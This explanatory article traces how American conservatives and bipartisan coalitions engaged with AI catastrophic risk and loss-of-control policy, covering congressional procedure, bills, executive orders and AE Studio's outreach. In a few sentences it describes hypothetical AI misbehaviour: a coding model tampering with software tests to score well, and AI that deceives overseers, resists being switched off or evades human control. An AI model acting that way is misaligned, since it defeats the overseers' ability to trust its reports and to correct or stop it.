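# Conservative and bipartisan engagement with AI risk in US policy

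## The risk, the factions of the right, and the votes a law needs

Since 2024, a growing number of American conservatives have begun to worry that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Before then, most people in American politics who voiced this worry worked in Silicon Valley or were on the left. Some of these conservatives have written bills with Democrats. Others on the right, including President Donald Trump, reject the premise. Trump called the issue a "hoax" in September 2026, according to *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) in the Capitol Hill newspaper Roll Call. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress through 2025 and 2026, so no AI law could pass without many Republican votes.

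### What the risk is

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. This is difficult because developers train a modern model instead of writing its behavior line by line. They reward outputs that score well, so the model learns whatever tendencies produced high scores, which may not be the ones they intended. For example, a coding model rewarded when software tests pass may learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests. If the system is weak, someone notices the tampering and retrains it, but tampering is much harder to detect when people cannot follow what the system is doing.

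Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. A misaligned system would cause it only if the system could also resist or evade correction and had enough access to computers, money or people to do so. A misaligned chatbot that its owner can switch off is a nuisance, but it is still under control. People discussing this risk keep returning to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work, because a misaligned system of that kind would be the hardest to correct.

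Catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers the chance of mass death or comparable damage from AI, whether by misuse, accident or loss of control. A model that helps a terrorist build a biological weapon poses a catastrophic risk even if it does exactly what its user intends. Some politicians who take that risk seriously think loss of control is science fiction, and a bill can address either danger without the other.

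A politician can also fight AI companies for years without holding any view on these dangers. Chatbots that harm children, jobs lost to AI, data centers (the warehouses of computers that train and run models) that raise power bills, and companies that train on copyrighted books without paying are separate complaints with separate remedies. An age limit on chatbots does not make the most capable model easier to control. Limits on data centers are a partial exception, since a company that cannot build them will train new models more slowly, but slowing AI down need not be their purpose. The data center bill that Senate Democrats blocked in 2026 dealt with household energy costs, and they objected that it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026).

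Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected in 2025 to a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. She told the AI news site Transformer, for its article *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the ban would have undone child-protection legislation Texas had just passed. Counting every such critic of the ban as worried about superintelligence would greatly overstate how far that worry has spread on the right.

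### Five groups on the right

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides conservatives into skeptics of AI, techno-optimists and a large business-minded middle. That division is a reasonable start, but some people within each camp want quite different laws, so five groups match the policy disputes more closely.

Populists distrust large corporations and elites. The best known are Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. Populists want government to protect workers from displacement and to stop a few technology companies from gaining too much power, though The American Conservative finds the skeptics' proposals on labor rather vague.

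Religious and family conservatives overlap with the populists, and Hawley speaks to both. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he attacked AI companies for their transhumanism, the ambition to use technology to overcome human limits, according to *The right’s looming war over AI* in the Christian magazine WORLD. This group's first priority is protecting children, for example by limiting minors' access to chatbots. It also wants lawmakers to rank human dignity above economic freedom.

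National security hawks care most about the contest with China. They want export controls that keep China from getting the most advanced AI chips, and many of them are otherwise friendly to the AI industry. The American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, two Washington think tanks, both hold this position.

Free-market conservatives want as little regulation as possible, and where rules are unavoidable they want industry to help write them. House Speaker Mike Johnson expressed this view when he said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," as Roll Call reported. The view has a long history. According to Lawfare, large majorities of both free-market conservatives and "new Democrats" regarded technology companies as the crown jewels of American enterprise during the internet's first phase.

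The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Republicans who favor fast AI development. Prominent members include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar until 2026. The group wants the federal government to block state AI laws, keep federal rules permissive and support a vast build-out of data centers. The American Conservative describes it as the smallest camp and attributes its "enormous influence" to intellectual energy, money and posts at the top of government.

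These groups do not divide neatly into two sides. Tim Estes, who founded a company that makes the internet safer for children, told The Daily Signal for *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* that the pro-family side had allied itself with both the populists and the national security side, and that none of the three agreed with the "tech accelerationist crowd". Estes has a stake in that alliance and calls his free-market opponents extremists, so his account is partly an attempt to win supporters. The dispute over chip exports supports one part of it, since Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, favor selling advanced chips to Chinese customers and the hawks oppose it.

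City Journal treats the dispute between techno-optimists and populists as a continuation of the one between libertarians and traditionalists, which has run through American conservatism since the Cold War. This fits the tech right and the religious conservatives well enough, but it leaves little room for the hawks, who will accept a good deal of government control over who may buy chips. Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* gives a more accurate account, listing several impulses (small government, suspicion of tech corporations, American jobs, strategic supremacy) that can clash within the same person.

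Most elected Republicans do not belong firmly to any of the louder factions. The American Conservative places the "overwhelming majority" of them in a business-minded middle that is generally pro-growth and anti-regulation, and describes this group as the easiest to sway. A bill about loss of control of AI therefore depends on the votes of legislators who have not thought much about the issue.

### How a bill becomes law

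After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, the chamber sends it to the committee that handles the subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, so the chair picks which ones advance to a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to report it to the full chamber. In the House, the majority party's leaders then generally decide which bills reach the floor, where a simple majority can pass them. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), published by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, describes these ordinary steps.

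Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where no rule allows a simple majority to end debate on most bills. Opponents can therefore filibuster, keeping debate open so that the final vote never comes. Ending debate requires a procedure called cloture, which takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. Because the rule counts all senators and not only those who vote, an absence helps the side that wants to block the bill. Opponents can usually force a cloture vote twice, once on whether to take up the bill and again on the bill itself. Since the 1970s, they have not needed to make long speeches because the threat of a filibuster has been enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *What’s the ‘Nuclear Option’ to Kill the Filibuster?* (2025).

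The Senate could abolish this threshold. Trump spent part of the summer of 2026 urging Republicans to do so to pass a voter ID bill, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026), but they did not. On December 1, when Democrats were about to take over the chamber, the Republican majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, asked Democrats to preserve the filibuster, as the RedState columnist Becker reported in *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement* (2026).

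The Senate of 2025 and 2026 had 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and two independents who sided with the Democrats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025). To reach 60 votes, a bill backed by every Republican needed seven votes from the minority, and a bill backed by all 47 members of the minority needed 13 Republicans, about one in four. The convinced populists were too few to supply 13 votes, so most of those votes would have had to come from the swayable middle.

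The threshold affects a bill long before the floor vote. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had enough Republicans on the committee to report an AI bill by majority vote, but a bill with only Republican support would have been seven votes short on the floor. In September 2026 he said that any markup would have to wait until after the election because "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

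The main exception is reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills. It limits Senate debate to 20 hours, so no cloture vote is necessary and a simple majority is enough. Under the Byrd rule, however, a senator can object to any provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its real purpose. If the presiding officer agrees, the provision drops out and the rest of the bill survives. Overruling the objection again takes three-fifths of the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) lists all the tests and explains that a change in the terms on which government pays out money can count as a budget change. A condition on federal grants to states therefore has a better chance of surviving the Byrd rule than a plain requirement that companies test their models, which would almost certainly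 fail.

Once both chambers have passed identical text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The table gives the arithmetic for every stage, counting independents as Democrats and assuming every member votes. The House figures use the May 2025 membership of 220 Republicans and 212 Democrats, with three seats vacant.

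| Stage | Votes needed | Democrats needed if all Republicans agree | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 217 | 0 | 5 |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 7 | 13 |
| Senate passage under reconciliation | 51 | 0 | 4 |
| House override of a veto | 288 | 68 | 76 |
| Senate override of a veto | 67 | 14 | 20 |

The president's opposition thus raises the number of Republicans that a Democratic-backed bill needs from 13 to 20 in the Senate, and from 5 to 76 in the House. Even without that opposition, five House Republicans may not be enough, because House leaders from the majority party can usually keep a bill off the floor. Veto overrides are rare, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the legislative process.

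The president can sign an executive order without a vote in Congress. The order directs federal agencies in how to use powers that the Constitution or existing laws already give the executive branch. UnHerd notes that Trump signed the first executive order on AI in 2019. The president can use an order to have an agency test models or to change what the government buys. An order cannot create a new crime or spend money that Congress has not provided, and courts can strike it down if it exceeds the president's authority. The next president can also revoke it quickly, which is the most serious weakness for anyone who wants rules that outlast one administration.

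### Preemption

Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. It rests on the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or it can forbid states to add anything. The dispute over AI is about whether to forbid additional state rules. An executive order is a weak tool for doing so because it cannot cancel a state statute by itself. It can direct federal lawyers to challenge the statute in court, or attach conditions to federal money where existing law permits.

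Much depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws it blocks. The 2025 moratorium proposal would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. A later bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would block state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would require large developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. Roll Call reported that Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has said she opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. Her position leaves room to bargain over the terms.

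Preemption is awkward for conservatives in a way that most regulation is not, because their wish for light rules conflicts with their wish to leave power with the states. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that advocates of states' rights and critics of Big Tech opposed the moratorium, while libertarians and other deregulators supported it. Democrats uniformly opposed it.

### Bipartisan bills and cross-partisan coalitions

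A bill is bipartisan when members of both parties sponsor or support it. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, are sponsoring one that would direct the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control.

A cross-partisan coalition is a looser alliance, in which groups from left and right support or oppose the same measure for their own reasons. Such a coalition opposed the moratorium. According to Transformer, it included Democratic Senator Ed Markey, independent Senator Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives, Bannon, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia. They had to agree only that the provision should be removed, not on what an AI law should contain. This kind of opposition is much easier to assemble than a majority for a new law, since 41 senators can block an ordinary bill even if they agree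 on nothing else. But the moratorium's backers had put it in the 2025 reconciliation bill, where 41 senators cannot prevent a final vote, so its opponents needed Republican support.

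## 2017 to early 2025: early cooperation and the link with Democrats

On July 15, 2017, Elon Musk warned a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". The association includes governors of both parties. According to WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada, had asked him with a grin whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk said that robots would do everything better than people, but that he was worried about more than jobs.

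Musk wanted a regulator, and he argued for one in terms that a skeptic of regulation could follow. In e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he says that governments usually wait until an industry has hurt people and the public is angry, then take years to set up an agency. He argues that society could survive that delay with cars and aircraft because they never threatened everyone at once, but that with AI, regulation would come too late. He also says that companies cannot slow down by themselves because competitors building AI would crush them, so a regulator has to slow all of them together.

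Arizona's Republican governor, Doug Ducey, questioned Musk's call for new rules, Higgins reported in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*. Ducey, who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, was surprised that anyone would want new ones before knowing what the problem was. He objected more to regulating AI than to Musk's warning about it.

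### The 2023 hearings and the licensing framework

In 2023 the Senate began to give the subject serious attention. Democrats controlled the chamber, so Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on technology and Hawley was its senior Republican. They held three hearings between May and September. At the first, Hawley said that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

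The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that the Republicans who spoke that day had quite different concerns. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, then devoted his questions to election manipulation and targeted advertising. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked who would pay songwriters. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that Congress might damage the technology out of ignorance and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone.

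Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, a conventional hawk and not a populist, asked for about as strong a form of regulation as anyone at the hearing proposed. He said that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and that he wanted an agency for AI that "issues them a license and can take it away". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed. When IBM's witness said existing regulators could oversee AI, Graham told her he could not understand how she could think so.

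Loss of control came up directly at a July hearing, recorded in a second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Blumenthal, who had read the witnesses' written testimony, opened the hearing by calling for research into countermeasures against AI that resists being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said most of his work in the past decade had been on how people can keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, warned that human-level systems might be only a few years away. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, focused on the nearer danger that AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks within two to three years.

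Hawley was worried about who would control AI rather than whether anyone could, which was Russell's concern. He listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and he described the "true nightmare" as a world in which two or three corporations control AI and act as governments unto themselves. His first questions to Amodei were about the size of Google's stake in Anthropic. A licensing agency might address both Hawley's concern and Russell's, which helps explain how the two senators could agree on one.

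They published their framework in September 2023. The text, in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would have needed programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents, and the oversight body could have audited applicants. People harmed by AI could have sued, and export controls would have kept advanced models and chips from China and Russia. The framework also called for watermarks on deepfakes, notice to people when AI makes decisions about them, and strict limits on generative AI for children. It does not mention loss of control, though its testing rules could have covered it.

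Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed the plan at the third hearing, and Blumenthal said he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, disputed the underlying danger, calling uncontrollable general AI "science fiction, not reality" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2025). He argued that AI is a program that takes an input and produces an output, and that people decide what to connect to the output. This is a fair point about a model that only answers questions, but it is much weaker when companies choose to connect models to computers and money, as they since have.

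The framework never became a bill. It was about a page long and didn't specify what tests a model had to pass or when the regulator should refuse a license. Meanwhile, Senate leaders ran their own process through a bipartisan working group, whose May 2024 roadmap favored research spending and left most rules to the committees. Hawley had predicted something like this in July 2023, when he complained that leaders of both parties talked about Big Tech but never brought meaningful legislation to the floor.

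One piece of the plan reached the Senate floor as a separate bill. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, does not protect generative AI. On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, saying that no committee had considered the bill and that heavy-handed regulation could stifle innovation, though he agreed that Section 230 was too broad, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). The bill also had opponents outside the Republican Party. The American Civil Liberties Union and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity had both signed a letter against it, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society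 Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023).

### Romney's framework on extreme risks

In April 2024, Mitt Romney of Utah, the 2012 Republican presidential nominee, proposed a narrower framework with Republican Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and independent Angus King of Maine. It dealt only with AI that could help someone cause a biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear disaster, leaving out children, jobs, bias and copyright. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed, quotes Romney on AI's "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large."

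The proposal covered only models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, and which were either general-purpose or intended for work in one of the dangerous fields. The senators expected this to catch future models and no existing ones. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) has the details, which follow a model through its life:

- Companies selling or renting large amounts of computing power would report big customers and check who they were, especially if they were foreign.
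- A developer would notify the government before training began, build in safeguards against the four dangers and secure the model against theft.
- Before release, the developer would need a license. A low-risk model might go out as open source, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

The senators left open who would do the licensing, suggesting the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of existing agencies modeled on the one that reviews foreign investment.

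The framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King was stricter than the Hawley-Blumenthal plan for the few models it covered, but it did not cover other models and addressed only misuse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about loss of control, praised the effort but asked the senators to widen it. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) points out that an autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even when its users mean well.

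The senators did not take that advice in their bill, which Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined as a fifth sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review models before release. Its testing standards could "only address" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Its closest provision to loss of control was a study, every two years, of "unforeseen challenges and new risks".

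Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, eight months after the framework and two weeks before the end of that Congress, when all unpassed bills expire. He had not sought reelection and left the Senate in January 2025. The bill had gone to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz was about to chair.

### Biden's order and its legal basis

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden acted without Congress by issuing an executive order. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens by listing the harms irresponsible AI could cause, starting with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, then harm to workers and competition, and finally risks to national security. A conservative reading from the top would have found a familiar progressive agenda well before any mention of catastrophe.

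Section 4.2 of the order mattered most for catastrophic risk. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government when they were training one and to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Covered models included any that might evade human control through deception, so the order addressed loss of control. The order did not require a license, and it gave the government no general power to stop a release.

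Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents broad powers over private industry for national defense. His administration argued that the security threat from AI justified using the law. Within three months, the tech lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were attacking the requirement, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024).

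Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that Biden had used the law for AI but not to speed up permits for chip factories, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). She was objecting to inconsistency, and so conceded that the power has its uses. A South Carolina Republican made a better argument at a House hearing. She said the act exists to secure critical goods in a war or a temporary emergency, but AI is not going away, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". The attorneys general of 20 states also thought the reporting duty lacked legal authority.

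Chilson (2024), a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the House he accepted that a president may gather information and tell agencies to apply their existing powers to AI. He thought some of those instructions were advisable, especially the ones about the government's own use of AI, but he objected to new obligations on private companies.

Defenders of the order could reply that the act has long let presidents survey private industry, and that a duty to report is much milder than a duty to ask permission. Still, the critics had a serious point about Congress's role, which Congress could have addressed by writing the reporting duty into law. Romney's bill offered a way to do that, using the same computing threshold as the order. Moran was the only other Republican sponsor.

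### "Woke AI" and effective altruism

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they called dangerous and said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. In its place they would support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform did not mention catastrophe or loss of control. Trump barely talked about AI during the campaign, according to *Trump is betting his presidency on AI* (Smith, 2025). In one interview he called deepfakes dangerous because they might start a nuclear war, and said the country had to be "very careful" with AI but must stay ahead of China.

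The phrase about left-wing ideas reflected conservatives' months-long complaint that companies and officials were using "safety" to build progressive politics into AI. Their best evidence came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform and of America's founders as people of color. Google apologized and stopped the tool from generating pictures of people. Companies and governments used the word "safety" both for concerns about this kind of content and for the question of whether people can control a powerful system. The Gemini episode had nothing to do with control, except perhaps as a small example of a model doing what its makers had not intended.

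Some Democrats encouraged the confusion between existential risk and other harms from AI. In a London speech in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris argued that when a faulty algorithm cuts off an old man's health coverage, that is existential for him. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a November 2024 post, the AI company AE Studio complained that the left had too often conflated existential risk with bias, and warned that the right was in danger of dismissing all safety work as "woke AI". The post also cites a 2024 letter to OpenAI about its safety procedures. Five senators from the Democratic side signed it and no Republicans did. AE Studio guessed that such a letter would have been bipartisan six to eight months earlier.

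The AI safety movement's own politics and funding strengthened its association with Democrats. Many people who worried early about AI catastrophe belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has given tens of millions of dollars to elect Democrats. Open Philanthropy also financed fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Another prominent backer, the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the biggest Democratic donors of 2022 before his exchange collapsed in fraud, though he later said he had secretly given about as much to Republicans.

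AE Studio found that fewer than 2% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers it surveyed in 2024 identified as conservative, so a Republican senator who wanted to hear about alignment from a fellow conservative would have had trouble finding one. The rest were not necessarily Democrats, since they could also be libertarians or centrists.

### What Republicans had and had not rejected

By the end of 2024 Republicans had rejected two parts of the safety agenda: the use of emergency powers to make companies report, and the provisions on bias and discrimination. They were divided on licensing. Graham, Hawley, Romney and Moran had proposed some form of it, Kennedy was unsure, and Cruz opposed heavy-handed rules generally. Export controls had Republican support throughout.

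Hardly any of them had taken a position on loss of control. The legal critics of Biden's order did not argue that AI would stay controllable, because their case was about presidential power. Even Romney, who took catastrophe seriously, wrote a bill about terrorists and hostile states rather than loss of control, and the Democrats who signed on to it left the issue out too.

Democrats did not all favor strict rules either. In September 2024 California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models. Musk had supported the bill a few weeks after endorsing Trump. AI safety was linked to the Democratic Party through staff, donors and vocabulary, but that link did not reliably predict how politicians would vote.

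### The revocation and Vance's two positions

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the order's reporting requirement permanent but had not finished it, so the requirement largely disappeared with the order. On January 23, Trump signed a replacement that called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and required officials to review everything done under the old order. The government's AI Safety Institute, created under Biden, continued to test models, and in June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

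Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy on February 11, 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as Black, and suggested that large companies asking for safety rules might want protection from competitors. He conceded that safety concerns would not all "go out the window". He treated loss of control as the wrong thing to focus on, but gave no reason to think it was impossible or even unlikely.

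Three months later, Vance sounded different in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. He said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research and people may lose control of them. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue and Americans could end up under the power of Chinese AI. He also thought the Catholic Church was better equipped than the American government to provide moral leadership on AI.

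The two statements are compatible, since a person can think the danger is real and still think that slowing down unilaterally would be worse. Vance had in effect applied Musk's 2017 argument to countries instead of companies, because a federal regulator can slow every American company at once but has no authority over a Chinese one. He did not offer a way to slow both countries, either in Paris or to Douthat.

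Vance may not have been free to offer one. As Smith observes, he built his business and political careers on Silicon Valley support, and a vice president has little independence from the president. By December 2025, one Republican operative was looking for a candidate to challenge Vance in the 2028 primary by opposing AI.

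## Late 2024: the argument for bringing conservatives in

Shortly after Trump won the 2024 election, AE Studio published *Making a conservative case for alignment* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI catastrophe. AE Studio is a for-profit software company that also does alignment research. Its staff had spent months pitching alignment to Republican lawmakers in case Trump won, and they wanted others to join them. They thought Trump would almost certainly govern during a critical period for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, so anyone who cared about alignment had to be able to talk to his party.

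### What AE Studio told Republicans

The company met people from the House's AI task force, senior congressional staff and think tank researchers. It started with technical basics and left policy for later. Its staff explained that developers do not really know what goes on inside their models, and that models keep improving as companies train them with more computing power. They also gave examples of weak security at leading AI companies and of Chinese theft of American technology. By their account, listeners reliably became alarmed and then proposed remedies themselves, such as giving the AI Safety Institute more money or having the Pentagon prepare for AGI.

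When lawmakers asked how to solve alignment, AE Studio recommended a joint public and private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It would fund many unconventional lines of research in the hope that a few would succeed. AE Studio does this kind of research itself, and it admits in a footnote that it was at first reluctant to recommend it.

The post presents alignment to conservatives in several ways. The most basic is that conservatives want to preserve what earlier generations built, and an AI that disempowers humanity would destroy all of it. The post cites Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who insisted on "thinking the unthinkable" about nuclear war, as a model for confronting such a danger.

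Another framing is that alignment is a form of innovation. If alignment research makes AI systems more useful, funding it strengthens American technology, and government can help with research money and light rules. AE Studio also cites policy writer Dean Ball's argument that Republicans may suit this task better than Democrats because they are less inclined to add unrelated social goals to a technical program.

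The post argues that the United States should lead China in both AI capability and safety, because an American AGI that nobody can control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one. It also suggests that Beijing might cooperate more readily with a strong America than with one seeking accommodation, and that Xi Jinping has his own reasons to fear a technology he cannot control.

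AE Studio was also encouraged by the people around Trump. Trump had called very powerful AI frightening. His daughter Ivanka had recommended *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicts AGI within a few years, and Musk was about to gain influence in the administration. This was the weakest part of the case because it depended on a few remarks by people the post itself describes as extremely unpredictable. Less than two years later, Trump was calling the danger a hoax.

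The pitch to Republicans was for research, national security and American leadership, and it included no duties on AI companies. The warm response from some lawmakers is therefore weak evidence of how they would have received a licensing bill.

### The survey behind the 98% figure

AE Studio wrote that over 98% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers it had surveyed "identified as everything-other-than-conservative". It had surveyed the two groups in separate online questionnaires in the spring of 2024. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports responses from about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible participant.

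Two of the effective altruists and four of the alignment researchers called themselves conservative. That is under 1% of the effective altruists, a little over 3% of the researchers, and about 1.6% of the combined sample, so the 98% figure does not hold for the researchers alone. About 80% of the effective altruists and 55% of the researchers called themselves at least somewhat progressive, and the rest held a wide variety of other views.

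One reader who quit the questionnaire partway through suspected that it had attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and the sample included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. This answers the concern about seniority fairly well, but a conservative engineer who works on reliable AI at a defense contractor and never reads either forum would probably not have seen the survey. The results therefore represent the forums' community better than the whole field of people doing relevant work.

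More than 60% of the alignment researchers also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which is in tension with AE Studio's pitch to Republican lawmakers that a conservative approach to alignment did not require slowing progress. The researchers generally disagreed that alignment and more capable AI were incompatible goals. This supports AE Studio's claim that one can pursue both, but it does not show that alignment research will be ready in time if nobody slows down.

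### Objections from readers

The most detailed criticism of the post concerned this promise of safety without delay. AE Studio hoped for what it called a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the extra cost of making a system aligned, so a negative one would mean that alignment makes a system better or cheaper. A commenter objected that this is impossible under the usual definition:

*alignment tax = lowest cost of training an aligned system with a given capability − lowest cost of training any system with that capability*

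The second group includes every aligned system, so the first cost cannot be lower than the second, and the tax cannot be negative.

A weaker version of AE Studio's hope may still be right, since alignment research may discover methods that every company adopts because they make models more useful. Training models on human feedback, which alignment researchers helped to develop, is a good example. The commenter expected that safety methods would eventually stop making models more useful. Today's methods help a model behave as people want, but a superintelligent system would already be able to do so, and the hard part would be making sure that it did. The commenter thought Republicans' positions could change more easily than the technical facts, and offered odds of at least ten to one that Republicans would accept a significant sacrifice for safety before research made it unnecessary for the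 most dangerous systems.

Another reader liked the outreach but worried that Congress might fund the Manhattan Project for safety out of real concern, only for an unexpectedly hawkish director to spend the money on making AI more powerful. The post includes no safeguard against this, and its comparison with a weapons program makes the danger easy to imagine.

Others objected to discussing ideology at all. One commenter, recalling how masks became a partisan symbol during the Covid pandemic, argued that even naming a party invites people to take sides, and that good arguments should persuade anyone. AE Studio replied that the subject had been turning partisan for almost a year. The commenter's advice would have been better a few years earlier, because by November 2024 a Republican staffer had probably heard of AI safety from someone who disliked it.

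A self-described centrist who votes for conservatives raised the separate question of whom an aligned AI obeys. He suspected that "alignment" in practice meant loyalty to the left-leaning companies that build the models, and he asked why a conservative should want that. He argued that a model that lectures its user is misaligned from the user's point of view, and that people in the field did not seem to care. AE Studio called his comment a good summary of the obstacles. It had asked lawmakers to support AI that keeps American values, but it never explained who would choose those values.

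Another reader noticed that a post about persuading conservatives never mentioned Christianity. AE Studio replied that it was writing for policymakers in Washington, who are not typical conservatives. This is reasonable for a briefing, though those policymakers answer to religious voters.

### The general argument, tested

Nobody in this discussion set out the whole case for conservative support step by step. Its parts recur in the post, the comments and later essays, and together they make an argument with five premises:

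1. AI policy that lasts has to come from Congress, and Congress rarely passes important laws without votes from both parties.
2. When power changes hands, the new majority reverses what the other party did alone.
3. Once a position marks someone as a Democrat or a Republican, evidence changes fewer minds.
4. Conservatives will listen to other conservatives about a new danger more readily than to people they regard as opponents.
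5. A movement with almost no conservatives will miss arguments and errors that conservatives would notice.

The conclusion is that people who want alignment policy need conservatives to help write it and argue for it, not just vote for it at the end.

Congress's record supports the claim about votes. The political scientists Frances Lee and James Curry examined 254 majority-party policy priorities over about 30 years. According to the University of Maryland, the majority clearly succeeded on only 10 (4%) without support from the other party's members and top leaders. Lee and Curry thought this had major implications for people lobbying on highly partisan subjects such as climate change. Some very large laws do pass on one party's votes, such as the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and the 2017 tax cuts, but each was among its party's highest priorities. In 2024, AI safety was not close to being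 a top priority for either party.

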